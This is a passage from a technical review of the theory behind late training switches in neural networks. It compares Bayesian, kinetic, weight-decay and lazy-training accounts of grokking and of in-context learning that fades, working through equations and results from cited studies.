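Wurgaft and colleagues tested it in three settings. In the first, the network sees a series of balls drawn from one of K urns and predicts the type of the next ball. In the second, it does in-context regression, with much the same setup as Carroll and colleagues used. In the third, it sees labelled items followed by a noisy version of one of them and predicts that item's label. They varied K from 4 to 4,096 and repeated the experiments with different network widths, context lengths and numbers of dimensions, which gave 72 maps of behaviour against t and K. They fitted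 the constants on 80% of the conditions and held out the other 20% to check the fit.

The predictions were very accurate. Averaged over the maps, R² was 0.97 in regression, the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement with the network's answers was 0.92 in classification. The model's value of p also correlated at 0.98 or more with how close the network's outputs were to the memorising predictor relative to the generalising one, a measure Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit the model. Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse; without α, for example, the model predicted memorisation much too early.

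This success has limits. The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mainly test whether the equation can interpolate. The model does not apply to the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. In three classification conditions, the networks memorised short lists much more readily than the compressed code sizes implied. Wurgaft and colleagues improved the fit by multiplying the generalising predictor's code size by five, but the need for this correction shows that compressed code size is an unreliable measure of what is simple for a transformer.

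The networks also departed from the prediction late in training. The equation implies that p should eventually approach 1, but with a constant learning rate the networks often levelled off before fully memorising. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the prediction. In regression, this worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, but failed with 5,000, a difference the equation does not explain.

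### Why grokking needs a different reading

In grokking, ΔL is close to zero and n is fixed, so the odds stay the same throughout training. If the generalising solution's LLC is lower by 20 and there are 1,000 training samples, the log odds in its favour are 20 ln 1,000, or about 138, ignoring constant terms. The posterior therefore favours the generalising solution from the beginning, and the formula gives no switching time.

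Changing the size of the dataset could still reverse the preference. If the constant terms favour memorising, the generalising solution becomes preferred only when n is large enough. This threshold is much like the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why a network with enough data takes so long to generalise.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore separate which solution is preferred from when training reaches it. They use Λ to rank solutions with nearly equal loss and attribute the timing to the optimiser. They argue that the ranking may still matter for training, because the noise in stochastic gradient descent can make the weights move roughly as if they were sampling from a posterior. The weights would then spend more time in regions with more low-loss volume.

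In two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starts, Λ rose to a peak after the networks had fitted the training pairs, then declined as accuracy on the other pairs improved. Λ was estimated from the training data alone. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until the switch was over, but then rose while Λ kept falling, so curvature is not a reliable substitute for Λ. The norm isn't one either, because a smooth change of coordinates can alter the norm of a solution but leaves Λ unchanged.

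Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for Λ, but these do not show that the generalising solution has the lower value. With modulus 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for memorising gives at most 27,136, while the generic formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896. The generic formula assumes that every hidden unit contributes something distinct, and Cullen and colleagues present it only as a reference value. The generalising solution would fall below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 distinct units. The memorising formula also holds the first layer fixed, so the two formulas cover different weights. The evidence for a lower Λ after grokking is the measured curve, but those runs used a little weight decay, so the curve does not rule out norm pressure as the cause.

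The ordering may not hold everywhere. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions a trial on fitting sine waves in which a wide memorising network had a lower Λ than a generalising one. The two networks had different architectures, so this was not a switch within one network, but it shows that a generalising network does not always have the lower Λ.

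Lakkapragada also tested whether the logarithm of the time to grok depends linearly on the change in free energy, a hypothesis adapted from the theory of chemical reaction rates. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the linear fit was weak. The slope was negative, which Lakkapragada took as support for the hypothesis, although the equation as written implies a positive slope. In another test, on 60 networks of the kind Chen and colleagues studied, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions.

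A weak result is unsurprising, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and the difference in energy between the states does not determine that height. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work. Until someone measures them, the Bayesian explanation of grokking needs a theory of the optimiser to predict when the switch happens.

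### Rational analysis and mechanism

Wurgaft and colleagues take their approach from cognitive science, where rational analysis explains behaviour as the best response to a learner's data, given its goal and limitations. Such an account can describe what is optimal without identifying what causes the change. The equation for the odds gives the mixture of predictors that a learner with a certain prior should use after t steps. It has no terms for gradients or parts of the network, and its constants come from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Gradient descent could produce the same curve through different processes, which might respond differently if an experimenter froze a layer or changed the optimiser.

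The equation for the odds treats the predictors only as competitors, so it cannot represent one predictor helping another to form. Singh and colleagues found such a case in their 2025 experiments. In-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself in their network. It needed the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it, because the two shared parts. They built a small mathematical model of this interaction and used it to find a set-up in which in-context learning lasted.

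Wurgaft and colleagues reply that an account based on one mechanism covers too few cases. Explanations of transient in-context learning often rely on the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier match in the context and copies what followed it. Their single-layer urn networks never form this circuit but still switch from generalising to memorising. They also point out that the equation predicts a lot from few parameters. An earlier method from Park and colleagues fits a separate mixture for every combination of t and K, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of the maps, and it cannot predict new combinations. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that they have not explained how training produces the trade-off and see work on mechanisms as complementary.

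This is a good defence of the equation as a summary of behaviour across many conditions, but it does not establish that posterior odds cause the switch. A kinetic model that produced the same curves would fit equally well. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given the constraints they assume. Because researchers can always add a constraint when a network departs from the prediction, the general claim that training is rational is very hard to refute. The equation is easier to test because it specifies how quickly evidence accumulates and how the penalty for memorising depends on K.

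## Stating the kinetic explanation as an equation

A kinetic equation gives the speed at which each solution grows. The simplest version assumes that two parts of a network add their outputs, contributing z₁ and z₂ to the score of the correct label. With two possible labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + exp(−z₁ − z₂)), and its gradient with respect to either contribution has the size

1 / (1 + exp(z₁ + z₂)).

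The gradient is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label, and it starts at 1/2. If the first part reaches a score of 5 while the second is still near zero, the gradient falls to 0.0067, and the second part learns about 75 times more slowly than before. The two parts share no weights, but whichever learns first removes the residual loss that the other needs to grow.

### The growth equations

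Nguyen and Reddy studied this competition in a small transformer trained on K random items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each input contained C = 100 labelled items, followed by one of them again without its label, so the network could either recall the label or copy it from the context. The network memorised the labels and never learned to copy them when K was well below 10,000, but it learned to copy when K was well above that.

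To explain this threshold, they replaced the network with a model in which a memorising part and a copying part add their scores. Two numbers describe the copying part. The sharpness b sets how strongly attention favours the matching item, whose share of the attention is e^b/(e^b + C − 1). The strength a sets how much the copied label counts. At b = 0 the matching item gets 1% of the attention, and at b = 4.6 it gets half. Early in training, gradient descent gives

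da/dt = (r/C)(e^b − ga)

db/dt = (r/C) a e^b,

where one unit of t is a fixed number of steps. The residual r is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and approaches zero as that part memorises the items. The factor g also depends on the memorising part and stays between 0 and 1.

The growth rate of each part of the copying mechanism depends on the other part. Sharper attention makes the copied label more useful, which raises a, and a larger a makes sharp attention more useful, which raises b. This feedback produces a long plateau followed by an abrupt rise. Memorising slows the growth of both a and b because it lowers r, which multiplies both rates.

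### When in-context learning arrives

While a is small, the term ga hardly matters. Dropping it and dividing the second equation by the first gives db/da = a, so b = b₀ + a²/2 if a starts at zero and b at b₀. Substituting this into the first equation and integrating over all positive a gives the condition for acquiring in-context learning,

I_K(t) = √(2π) C e^(−b₀), where I_K(t) is twice the integral of r from 0 to t.

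I_K grows more slowly as the network memorises. If the labels change at every step, the network cannot memorise them, so r stays at 1/2 and I_K grows at a constant rate. In-context learning then appears at t = √(2π) C e^(−b₀), which is about 251 units for C = 100 and b₀ = 0. Starting at b₀ = −0.5 delays it to 413 units, and starting at 0.5 brings it forward to 152. Small random differences in the starting weights should therefore produce a few very late runs. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed this with about 100 runs for each context length, and found that the median time grew in proportion to C.

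With fixed labels, I_K levels off at a finite value, I_K(∞), if the network can memorise all K items fast enough. In-context learning then arrives only if the value it requires is lower than I_K(∞). Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part by itself on between 500 and 50,000 items and found that I_K(∞) grew roughly as K^0.7. At the threshold K*, the required value equals I_K(∞), so C is proportional to K*^0.7, and K* is proportional to C^(1/0.7), or about C^1.43. The measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41.

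This is strong evidence for a race, because Nguyen and Reddy derived the prediction from a measurement on one part of the network and an equation for the other, without fitting it to the thresholds. It also counts against the idea that these networks learn to copy because they have run out of capacity to memorise. But the close match is partly luck, since a memorisation exponent of 0.68 or 0.72 would have given a prediction of 1.47 or 1.39. The theory also does not derive the exponent of 0.7, which might differ in another architecture.

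The stopping clock also explains why runs near the threshold end in one of two ways. A run either switches while the clock is still moving or never switches, depending on whether the reading it needs is slightly below or slightly above the clock's final reading. With K = 9,666 and about 250 random starts, most networks either learned to copy early or still had not after 450,000 steps, with few in between.

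The kinetic explanation also predicts that balancing the labels in a context makes a network less likely to acquire in-context learning. When the labels are random, one usually outnumbers the other, and the more common one is slightly more likely to be correct. This small bias pushes a above zero and starts the feedback. With exactly 50 of each label, the bias disappears, and a and b can drift towards negative values, where the network does not learn to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks at each K on such balanced contexts. Many more failed to acquire in-context learning than with random labels, and the threshold rose greatly.

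### Fading requires a penalty

These results concern the arrival of in-context learning. The late switch comes when it fades, and here the model is a hybrid. Once the network can copy, its loss is approximately m e^(−a), where m measures how much the memorising part leaves unexplained. (It is the average of e^(−z) over the items, with z the memorising part's score for the correct label.) With an L2 penalty of strength λₐ on a alone,

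da/dt = m e^(−a) − λₐa.

If λₐ is zero, the right-hand side is always positive. The strength of copying then grows more and more slowly but never falls, so in-context learning does not fade.

With a penalty, a settles where the two terms balance, at

a = W(m/λₐ),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x e^x. As the network memorises, m falls and a follows it down. With λₐ = 0.001, a is about 5.2 when m = 1, 3.4 when m = 0.1, 1.7 when m = 0.01 and 0.6 when m = 0.001. In-context learning therefore fades when m has fallen to roughly the size of λₐ. This takes a long time because the factor e^(−a) also slows the memorising part, by about 190 times when a is 5.2.

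Slow memorisation thus sets the timescale, and the penalty removes the copying. A stronger penalty makes in-context learning fade sooner, as the norm-pressure explanation would also predict. Nguyen and Reddy saw this when they varied the weight decay on the attention layer. With very weak decay they saw no fading before training ended, and with very strong decay the network never learned to copy.

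They also tested whether the scores of the two parts add. If the query's item is missing from the context, a copying network picks a random label, which is wrong half the time. The loss is about a when the label is wrong, so the average loss on these sequences (the in-weights loss) is a/2. On new items that do appear in the context, the loss (the in-context loss) is about e^(−a). The in-weights loss should therefore be minus half the natural logarithm of the in-context loss. For example, an in-context loss of 0.01 should go with an in-weights loss of 2.3. Runs in which in-context learning faded followed this relation closely.

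The result at zero penalty does not carry over to larger networks. Both the 2023 Omniglot networks and the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues lost in-context learning without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy note that the effect of regularisation is hard to trace through a network whose parts interact, but the Omniglot and regression networks had no regularisation, so something else must have removed their earlier solution.

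### Solutions that share parts

One candidate is competition for the same weights, which the model of independent parts leaves out. To show that the two strategies in their two-layer network share parts, Singh and colleagues moved weights from one run to another. They first trained a network on sequences whose labels changed from one context to the next, so that only in-context learning could help, and training stalled on a long plateau. When they fixed the second layer's weights at their values from the end of an ordinary run, after in-context learning had faded, the same training succeeded quickly.

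Those weights might have kept traces of the earlier in-context phase, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on data that in-context learning could not solve. Its second layer helped only if they took it after about 10 to 32 million sequences. The later strategy therefore builds a component that in-context learning can use, and then specialises it. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, progress on one solution can only slow the other.

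In another experiment, Singh and colleagues blocked in-context learning throughout training by preventing the first layer from attending to the previous token. If in-context learning normally reduces the residual loss that drives its successor's growth, blocking it should make the successor grow much faster. But the successor developed on nearly the same curve as it did without the block. They were testing whether the successor needs in-context learning first, and they give curves instead of a measured change in speed, so a modest effect is possible. If in-context learning slowed the successor as much as Nguyen and Reddy's equations predict, though, blocking it should have produced an obvious speedup.

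To model these results, they used a loss of the form

(E₁ + μ)E₂ + c‖p₁‖²‖p₂‖².

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the in-context strategy and its successor. The two strategies share two components, and each also has one of its own, p₁ and p₂ respectively. p₂ is larger, so it is slower to learn. The constant μ leaves some loss that only the successor can remove, and c sets how strongly p₁ and p₂ exclude each other. In simulations, the in-context strategy formed first and then disappeared, although the loss contains no ordinary weight penalty. When μ was set to 0, the in-context strategy stayed.

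The last term pushes p₁ towards zero at a rate of 2c‖p₂‖² times p₁, exactly as weight decay of that strength would, so the rival strategy in effect acts as the penalty. Singh and colleagues added this term by hand to represent what they saw in the first layer, so the simulation shows that such competition would be sufficient but does not explain where it comes from. The constant μ is a difference in the loss that the two strategies can reach, so it does not describe speed either.

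They tested the role of μ by changing the data. In the ordinary task, the matching image in the context is a different drawing of the same character, which may make in-context matching less exact than recall. When they used the identical image instead, in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, although it had not completely faded there even with the ordinary data. Speed therefore explains why in-context learning came first, but its disappearance depended on its slightly higher final loss.

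Which part the solutions share depends on the task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits of a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from K random Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. The generalising and memorising circuits both used a first layer that attended to the previous symbol, but the second layer played a different role in each. This is the reverse of the Omniglot network.

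Above a lower threshold in K, the generalising circuit appeared after the same number of steps regardless of K. This fits a race, because the network has memorised too little by the time the circuit appears to reduce the residual loss. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to such a race. They also report an upper threshold, above which the network appears to generalise indefinitely, and the switch comes later and later as K approaches it. They attribute the upper threshold to a limit on what the network can represent, so their account does not rely on speed alone.

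### Regret and sample counts

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains fading with a model that has no penalty or shared parts. The model has an in-weights predictor, which is a table with one entry per item, and an in-context predictor, which averages the labels in the context. A gate sets how much the model relies on each predictor for a given input.

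The table's excess loss for an item that it has seen N times is at most about ((c − 1)/2)(ln N)/N, where c is the number of labels, and it approaches zero as N grows. The in-context predictor can start well, but it never excludes irrelevant labels completely, so its loss has a floor. For example, with ten classes and eight context labels, four of them irrelevant, the settings in one of their plots give a floor of about 0.13. The table's bound falls below that after the network has seen the item about 185 times. If K items appear equally often in batches of size B, this takes about 185K/B steps.

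A learner's regret is its accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Chan and colleagues prove that if the gate's regret and the table's regret both grow more slowly than the number of samples, the model's average loss approaches that of the best table or falls below it. Ordinary gradient descent meets this condition in their setting. The best fixed gate is determined by total losses over all of training, so the table has to make up for its poor start before that gate favours it.

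In the regret account, unlike the residual-loss model, each of Chan and colleagues' predictors trains on its own loss, so the in-context predictor's success does not slow the table's learning. This makes the regret account a better fit for Singh and colleagues' blocking experiment. However, it assumes separate predictors and a gate, and a transformer trained on one combined loss need not contain either.

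The theory correctly predicted several trends in small transformers. In-context learning disappeared sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and it lasted longer when there were more rare classes. In-context learning did not disappear when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable. But these experiments compared training sets of different sizes, from 64 examples to about a million, with 50,000 updates each. They show that more data favours memorising labels, but do not time a switch within one run. Chan and colleagues also leave open what happens when both predictors can reach the same loss, as in the original Omniglot task. Singh and colleagues' result with identical images suggests that the two predictors were never quite equal on that task.

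Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a similar sample count for the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues, with C draws in each training document. An ideal learner that has to discover the contents of the urns from n documents has an excess loss of about

K(v − 1)/(2nC),

where v is the number of ball types. The numerator counts the unknown proportions, and nC is the number of draws. With 512 urns, 32 types and 128 draws per document, the excess falls to 0.01 after about 6,200 documents. The general rule for unseen urns needs an amount of data that depends on v but not on K, so for large K it becomes learnable first. Trained transformers followed both predictions without any fitted constants.

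This formula does not include the learning rate or the starting weights, so it gives the amount of data the memorising solution needs regardless of the optimiser's speed. In runs that draw fresh samples at every step, data and training time increase together, so a delay that grows with K could be due to either.

### Fixed features before learned ones

In grokking, the slow process is the learning of new features. Near its starting weights w₀, a network's output is approximately

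f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀).

As long as this holds, training is lazy, meaning that the network only adjusts how it combines features fixed by its random starting weights. Multiplying the output by a large factor makes training lazier, and so do large starting weights. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* varies this output scale in experiments, lowering the learning rate as the scale grows so that the early fit takes equally long.

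In the main task, the target was the square of the input's component along a hidden direction. The network's initial features favoured linear functions, which are useless for this target. With inputs of D coordinates, a network with fixed features needs about D² samples, while one that learns features can learn the target from about D. When the number of samples is between these two, a network can fit the training data without generalising at first, then generalise later. In one run with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the test loss rose while the network relied on linear functions, then fell after 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data as the weights aligned with the hidden direction. A larger output scale lengthened the delay before generalisation, and a small one removed it.

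The weight norm rose during this run and in a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay, so grokking does not always require the norm to fall. The paper also attributes the delay caused by large starting weights to lazy training, since increasing the output scale has the same effect without changing the starting weights. In a two-layer network, the curves depended mainly on the output scale times the square of the starting weight size.

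Lowering the output scale also removed the delay in the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed it too, and raising the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 then brought it back. This shows that laziness affects the timing even with weight decay, but it does not rule out norm pressure in that network, because both were present. The transformer still grokked even though its loss departed from the lazy prediction early on. The paper therefore calls the transition from lazy training sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

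*Position* (2025) goes further and treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point. It recommends making the starting weights smaller relative to the target, for example by shrinking the weights or scaling up the target, so that the network learns features from the beginning.

### A delay without weight decay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a model that lets one calculate the delay. Each input contains one useful feature, equal to the label times a small signal strength s, and d random features unrelated to the label. The network multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each random feature by a single weight. Let θ = suv be the useful feature's contribution to the output; θ should reach 1.

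With n training samples and d smaller than n, the random features quickly fit as much of the training labels as they can. They leave a fraction ρ = 1 − d/n of the loss, which drives the useful feature. Without weight decay, and with u and v equal at the start,

dθ/dt ≈ 2sρθ(1 − θ).

The time from θ₀ to θ₁ is therefore

t = (1/(2sρ)) ln[θ₁(1 − θ₀) / (θ₀(1 − θ₁))].

In one of their settings, n = 400, d = 360 and s = 0.01, so ρ = 0.1. The random features reduce the training loss from 0.5 to about 0.05, enough to classify nearly all the training cases correctly. Reaching 95% test accuracy requires θ = 0.83, which takes about 4,250 units of time starting from θ₀ = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in θ₀ adds about 1,150 units. In simulations without weight decay, the delay grew in proportion to ln(1/θ₀), as the formula predicts.

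Weight decay lengthens this delay. With λ = 0.0001, the same calculation gives about 5,170 units, and with λ = 0.001 the network never reaches 95%. A weak signal requires large weights. At θ = 1, u² + v² is 200, while the squared norm of the memorising weights is about 9. The generalising solution therefore has a much larger norm, so penalising the norm hinders the switch to it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by contrast, the slow phase exists only because of weight decay.

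If d is larger than n, the random features can fit the training labels perfectly. Nothing then drives learning of the useful feature, so test accuracy stays at chance. The delay without weight decay therefore depends on incomplete memorisation. The model is also simpler than real grokking because the useful feature is already present in the input. Gning and Dohmatob leave feature discovery to future work.

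Even here, the internals and the behaviour can change at different times. When d is almost equal to n, the weights on the random features are so large that they keep the predictions inaccurate long after θ has passed any fixed level. With n = 400, d = 395 and s = 0.1, the formula for this case gives an extra delay of about 880 units.

### What a purely kinetic explanation forbids

In a purely kinetic explanation, two independent parts of the network grow only because this reduces the training loss. There is no penalty on the weights and no random motion that could move the network from one solution to another. The explanation therefore rules out several observations.

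A network cannot switch if its first solution leaves no gradient. An experimenter can check whether any gradient remains by measuring it on the later solution's weights during the plateau. Low training loss does not rule out a kinetic switch, since a small gradient can act for a long time. The switch also cannot raise the training loss, at least with small steps on the full data set.

Under the kinetic explanation, the earlier solution cannot lose strength. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, when there is no penalty, a can only grow. Accuracy on an in-context evaluator could still fall, because a growing memorising part could outweigh an intact copying part on new items. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the copying part separately. Singh and colleagues did so and found that the first layer had stopped attending to the previous token, so the earlier solution did disappear in their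 network.

Under the kinetic explanation, if the faster solution normally removes most of the loss, blocking it must change the slower one's growth. The results of Singh and colleagues' blocking experiment come close to directly contradicting this prediction.

Finally, the kinetic explanation implies that a network that has switched cannot go back while it still fits its training data. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks did return to memorising while still fitting theirs. Their residual loss was close to zero, so a difference in learning speed does not explain the change. Weight decay, which was used in training these networks, could explain it.

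## Finding where the explanations are the same mathematics

Most experiments on late switches combine weight decay, limited data and parts of a network that learn at different speeds, so more than one explanation can apply to the same run. Five results from learning theory also show that one explanation is mathematically equivalent to another, exactly or approximately, but each result holds only under certain conditions. An experiment can separate the explanations where those conditions fail.

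### An L2 penalty as a Gaussian prior

Suppose that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². The negative logarithm of the prior density is then V/(2σ²) plus a constant, where V is the squared weight norm. Since L is the mean negative log-likelihood per sample, the negative log posterior is

nL(w) + V/(2σ²),

again up to a constant. Dividing by n leaves the minimum where it is and gives L(w) + V/(2nσ²). This is the penalised loss L(w) + (λ/2)V with

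λ = 1/(nσ²).

With n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, λ is 0.0001.

An experimenter who doubles n but leaves λ at 0.0001 therefore also halves the prior variance. Keeping the prior fixed requires halving λ. This doubles the time the weights take to drift to a lower norm, which is about 1/(ηλ) steps, or nσ²/η, and would not change if λ stayed fixed. The posterior contains no learning rate, so the equivalence covers the weights that minimise the loss but not the time training takes to reach them.

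It also covers only the peak of the posterior. Suppose n is 10,000 and solution X's lowest penalised loss is 0.001 below solution Y's. The posterior density at X's peak is then e^10, or about 22,000, times higher. But if Y's LLC is lower by 2, the volume of good weights around Y is larger by a factor of roughly n², or 100 million. By the free-energy formula, Y then has about 4,500 times the posterior probability of X. Gradient descent that finds the lowest penalised loss ends at X, while a sampler from the posterior spends nearly all its time near Y. A good test case would therefore be a pair of solutions where one has the lower penalised loss and the other has the lower free energy.

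Much of the evidence on grokking comes from networks trained with AdamW, where the equivalence fails. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. It treats an L2 penalty as part of the gradient and divides that too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW shrinks every weight at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no L2 coefficient reproduces this kind of decay when the optimiser scales each weight's gradient differently. If the divisor dᵢ for each weight stayed constant, the decay would match the penalty (λ/2)Σdᵢwᵢ², which is a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nλdᵢ) for weight i. Adam updates its divisors at every step, so the matching prior would have to change too.

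*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if full-batch training with AdamW converges, it converges to a stationary point of the training loss inside a box where no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. With λ = 1, every weight ends between −1 and 1. The theorem requires that the learning rate never rise and that its sum over all steps be infinite, and it restricts Adam's two averaging constants. A flat prior over the box would have the same effect. Such a prior gives no reason to prefer one perfectly fitting solution in the box to another.

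Xie and Li leave out the small constant that implementations add to Adam's divisor, usually 10⁻⁸. If ε₀ is that constant, full-batch training comes to rest where the gradient for each weight is

−ε₀λwᵢ / (1 − λ|wᵢ|).

Well inside the box, this is the condition for an L2 penalty of strength ε₀λ. With λ = 1 and n = 10,000, the matching prior variance is 10,000, whereas the formula 1/(nλ) would give 0.0001. AdamW can therefore still favour small weights among solutions that fit, but the width of a prior can't be inferred from AdamW's nominal λ.

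Convergence is itself an assumption. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that AdamW lacks a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during training, that could be used to prove it. Other optimisers imply other constraints. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives a constraint for Muon that limits how far each weight matrix can stretch an input. Even ordinary momentum breaks the equivalence, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out. At β = 0.9, the two forms of decay differ tenfold, so decay applied directly to the weights matches a prior whose variance is ten times 1/(nλ).

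These failures do not rule out every Bayesian explanation of weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter describe a theory by Aitchison in which the optimiser tracks a target that moves slightly at each step, and the decay comes from a prior on that movement. Evidence against a fixed Gaussian prior on the weights is not evidence against this theory, so an experimenter has to specify the prior before testing it.

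### Early stopping as a weakening penalty

The second correspondence links training time to the strength of a penalty. Consider linear regression where the weights start at zero and the loss is half the mean squared error. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, let w* be the weight that fits the data best. Gradient flow follows

dw/dt = s(w* − w),

where one unit of t is 1/η steps. By time t it has therefore learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of w*. Ridge regression minimises (s/2)(w* − w)² + (λ/2)w² and learns a fraction s/(s + λ). Setting λ = 1/t makes this s/(s + 1/t), which is close to the fraction for gradient flow when ts is small.

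| ts | Gradient flow stopped at t | Ridge regression with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.91 |

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, for every t and any set of inputs. The first fraction is never more than 1.2985 times the second, and squaring 1.2985 gives the bound. With the best stopping time and the best penalty, the ratio of average errors is at most 1.22.

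The two methods' errors can be much closer than the bound guarantees. In a simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 input features, the ratio reached 1.22 when Ali and colleagues matched the methods by λ = 1/t, but only 1.005 when they matched by the norm of the weights. At least in regression, comparing errors at equal norm is a poor way to tell a penalty from a short training run.

The correspondence also connects training time to the amount of data. If the noise variance is 1, a Gaussian prior with variance σ² gives λ = 1/(nσ²), and setting this equal to 1/t gives t = nσ². Training longer then weakens the shrinkage much as adding data would under a fixed prior. Bayesian accounts of late switches need to substitute training time for data, and here that substitution follows from the equations.

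A power law for the timing cannot separate the two readings, because both give times proportional to 1/s. Gradient flow has learned half of a direction at t = 0.69/s, and the weakening ridge penalty allows half at t = 1/s. The shape of the curve is more informative, because the time to reach 95% is 4.3 times the time to reach half under gradient flow and 19 times under the ridge penalty.

A different prior removes even this discrepancy. Ali and colleagues showed that stopped gradient flow is the exact solution of a regression problem with a penalty of s/(e^(ts) − 1) on each direction, which makes it the best Bayesian estimate under a Gaussian prior whose variance increases with t and depends on the training inputs. An experimenter who chooses the prior after seeing the training curve can fit this case perfectly, so the Bayesian explanation is testable here only if the experimenter fixes the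 prior in advance.

The match also needs a start at zero. From a starting weight w₀, gradient flow gives

w(t) = (1 − e^(−ts))w* + e^(−ts)w₀.

If the inputs do not vary along a direction, s is zero and the weight stays at w₀, whereas any ridge penalty drives it to zero. The slow drift in the norm-pressure explanation happens along such directions, so longer training cannot replace weight decay there. Large starting weights and a training set that leaves many directions free would separate the effects of longer training and weight decay.

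The match between training time and ridge penalty also depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) matches a continuous-time version of momentum to ridge regression at t = √(2/λ) and bounds the ratio of their errors by 1.54. Training ten times longer then corresponds to a penalty 100 times weaker. In high-dimensional regression, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly efficient after long training, while the best early stopping cannot.

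### Small starting weights as a penalty on rank

The rank of a linear network is the number of independent input-output patterns it uses. A penalty on rank would make a network learn a few strong patterns first, but small starting weights can have the same effect. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this for a linear network with two layers of weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

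They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The task then splits into patterns of different strengths q. For one pattern, let a and b be the sizes of its weights in the two layers and u = ab the amount the network has learned. If the starting weights do not mix the patterns, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(q − u) and db/dt = a(q − u).

Multiplying the first equation by b and the second by a, then adding them, gives

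du/dt = (a² + b²)(q − u).

If a and b start equal, a² + b² remains equal to 2u, and the network has learned half the pattern at

t = (1/(2q)) ln(q/u₀ − 1),

where u₀ is the starting value of u. With u₀ = 0.001, this time is about 1.0 for q = 4, 3.5 for q = 1 and 11 for q = 0.25. At t = 2, the network has learned over 99.9% of the strongest pattern but only about 5% of the next. Each pattern rises along an S-shaped curve with a long, flat beginning, so the network goes through abrupt stages of increasing rank without any penalty.

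Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also approximated training from small random weights and training of a nonlinear network on the same task. They expected its accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

Large starting weights remove the ordering. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, a² + b² starts at 100 and hardly changes while the network learns patterns of these strengths. The network therefore learns each pattern at nearly the same rate, whatever the value of q. A real penalty on rank would still affect which patterns the network keeps.

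Training for longer is another way to separate the two. Without a penalty, the network eventually learns every pattern for which it has enough hidden units. With an L2 penalty on both layers and equal a and b, the growth equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(q − λ − u).

With the penalty, a pattern weaker than λ never appears, and a pattern of strength q greater than λ ends at q − λ. The penalty also slows the growth of every pattern, so stronger weight decay delays this kind of switch.

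In L2-regularized linear networks, the norm-pressure explanation also overlaps with the Bayesian preference for simple solutions. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) uses the fact that a linear network with κ layers needs a squared norm of at least κq^(2/κ) to represent a pattern of strength q. A pattern of strength 0.0001 therefore needs 0.0001 times the squared norm of a pattern of strength 1 in a two-layer network, but 0.01 times in a four-layer network. As depth increases, the L2 penalty comes closer to counting patterns regardless of their strength, which amounts to measuring rank. A fall in rank under weight decay is therefore evidence for both explanations.

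The Bayesian and kinetic laws for when a new pattern is learned differ. With unit noise variance, learning a pattern lowers the loss by q²/2, so adding it lowers the free energy once n/ln n exceeds 2ΔΛ/q², where n is the amount of data and ΔΛ is the added complexity. Halving q therefore requires roughly four times as much data, but only about twice as much training time in the equation of Saxe and colleagues. The difference remains when training time is treated as data if evidence grows more slowly than time, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' model, because the delay would then grow faster than 1/q² as q shrinks.

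### Fast learning as evidence

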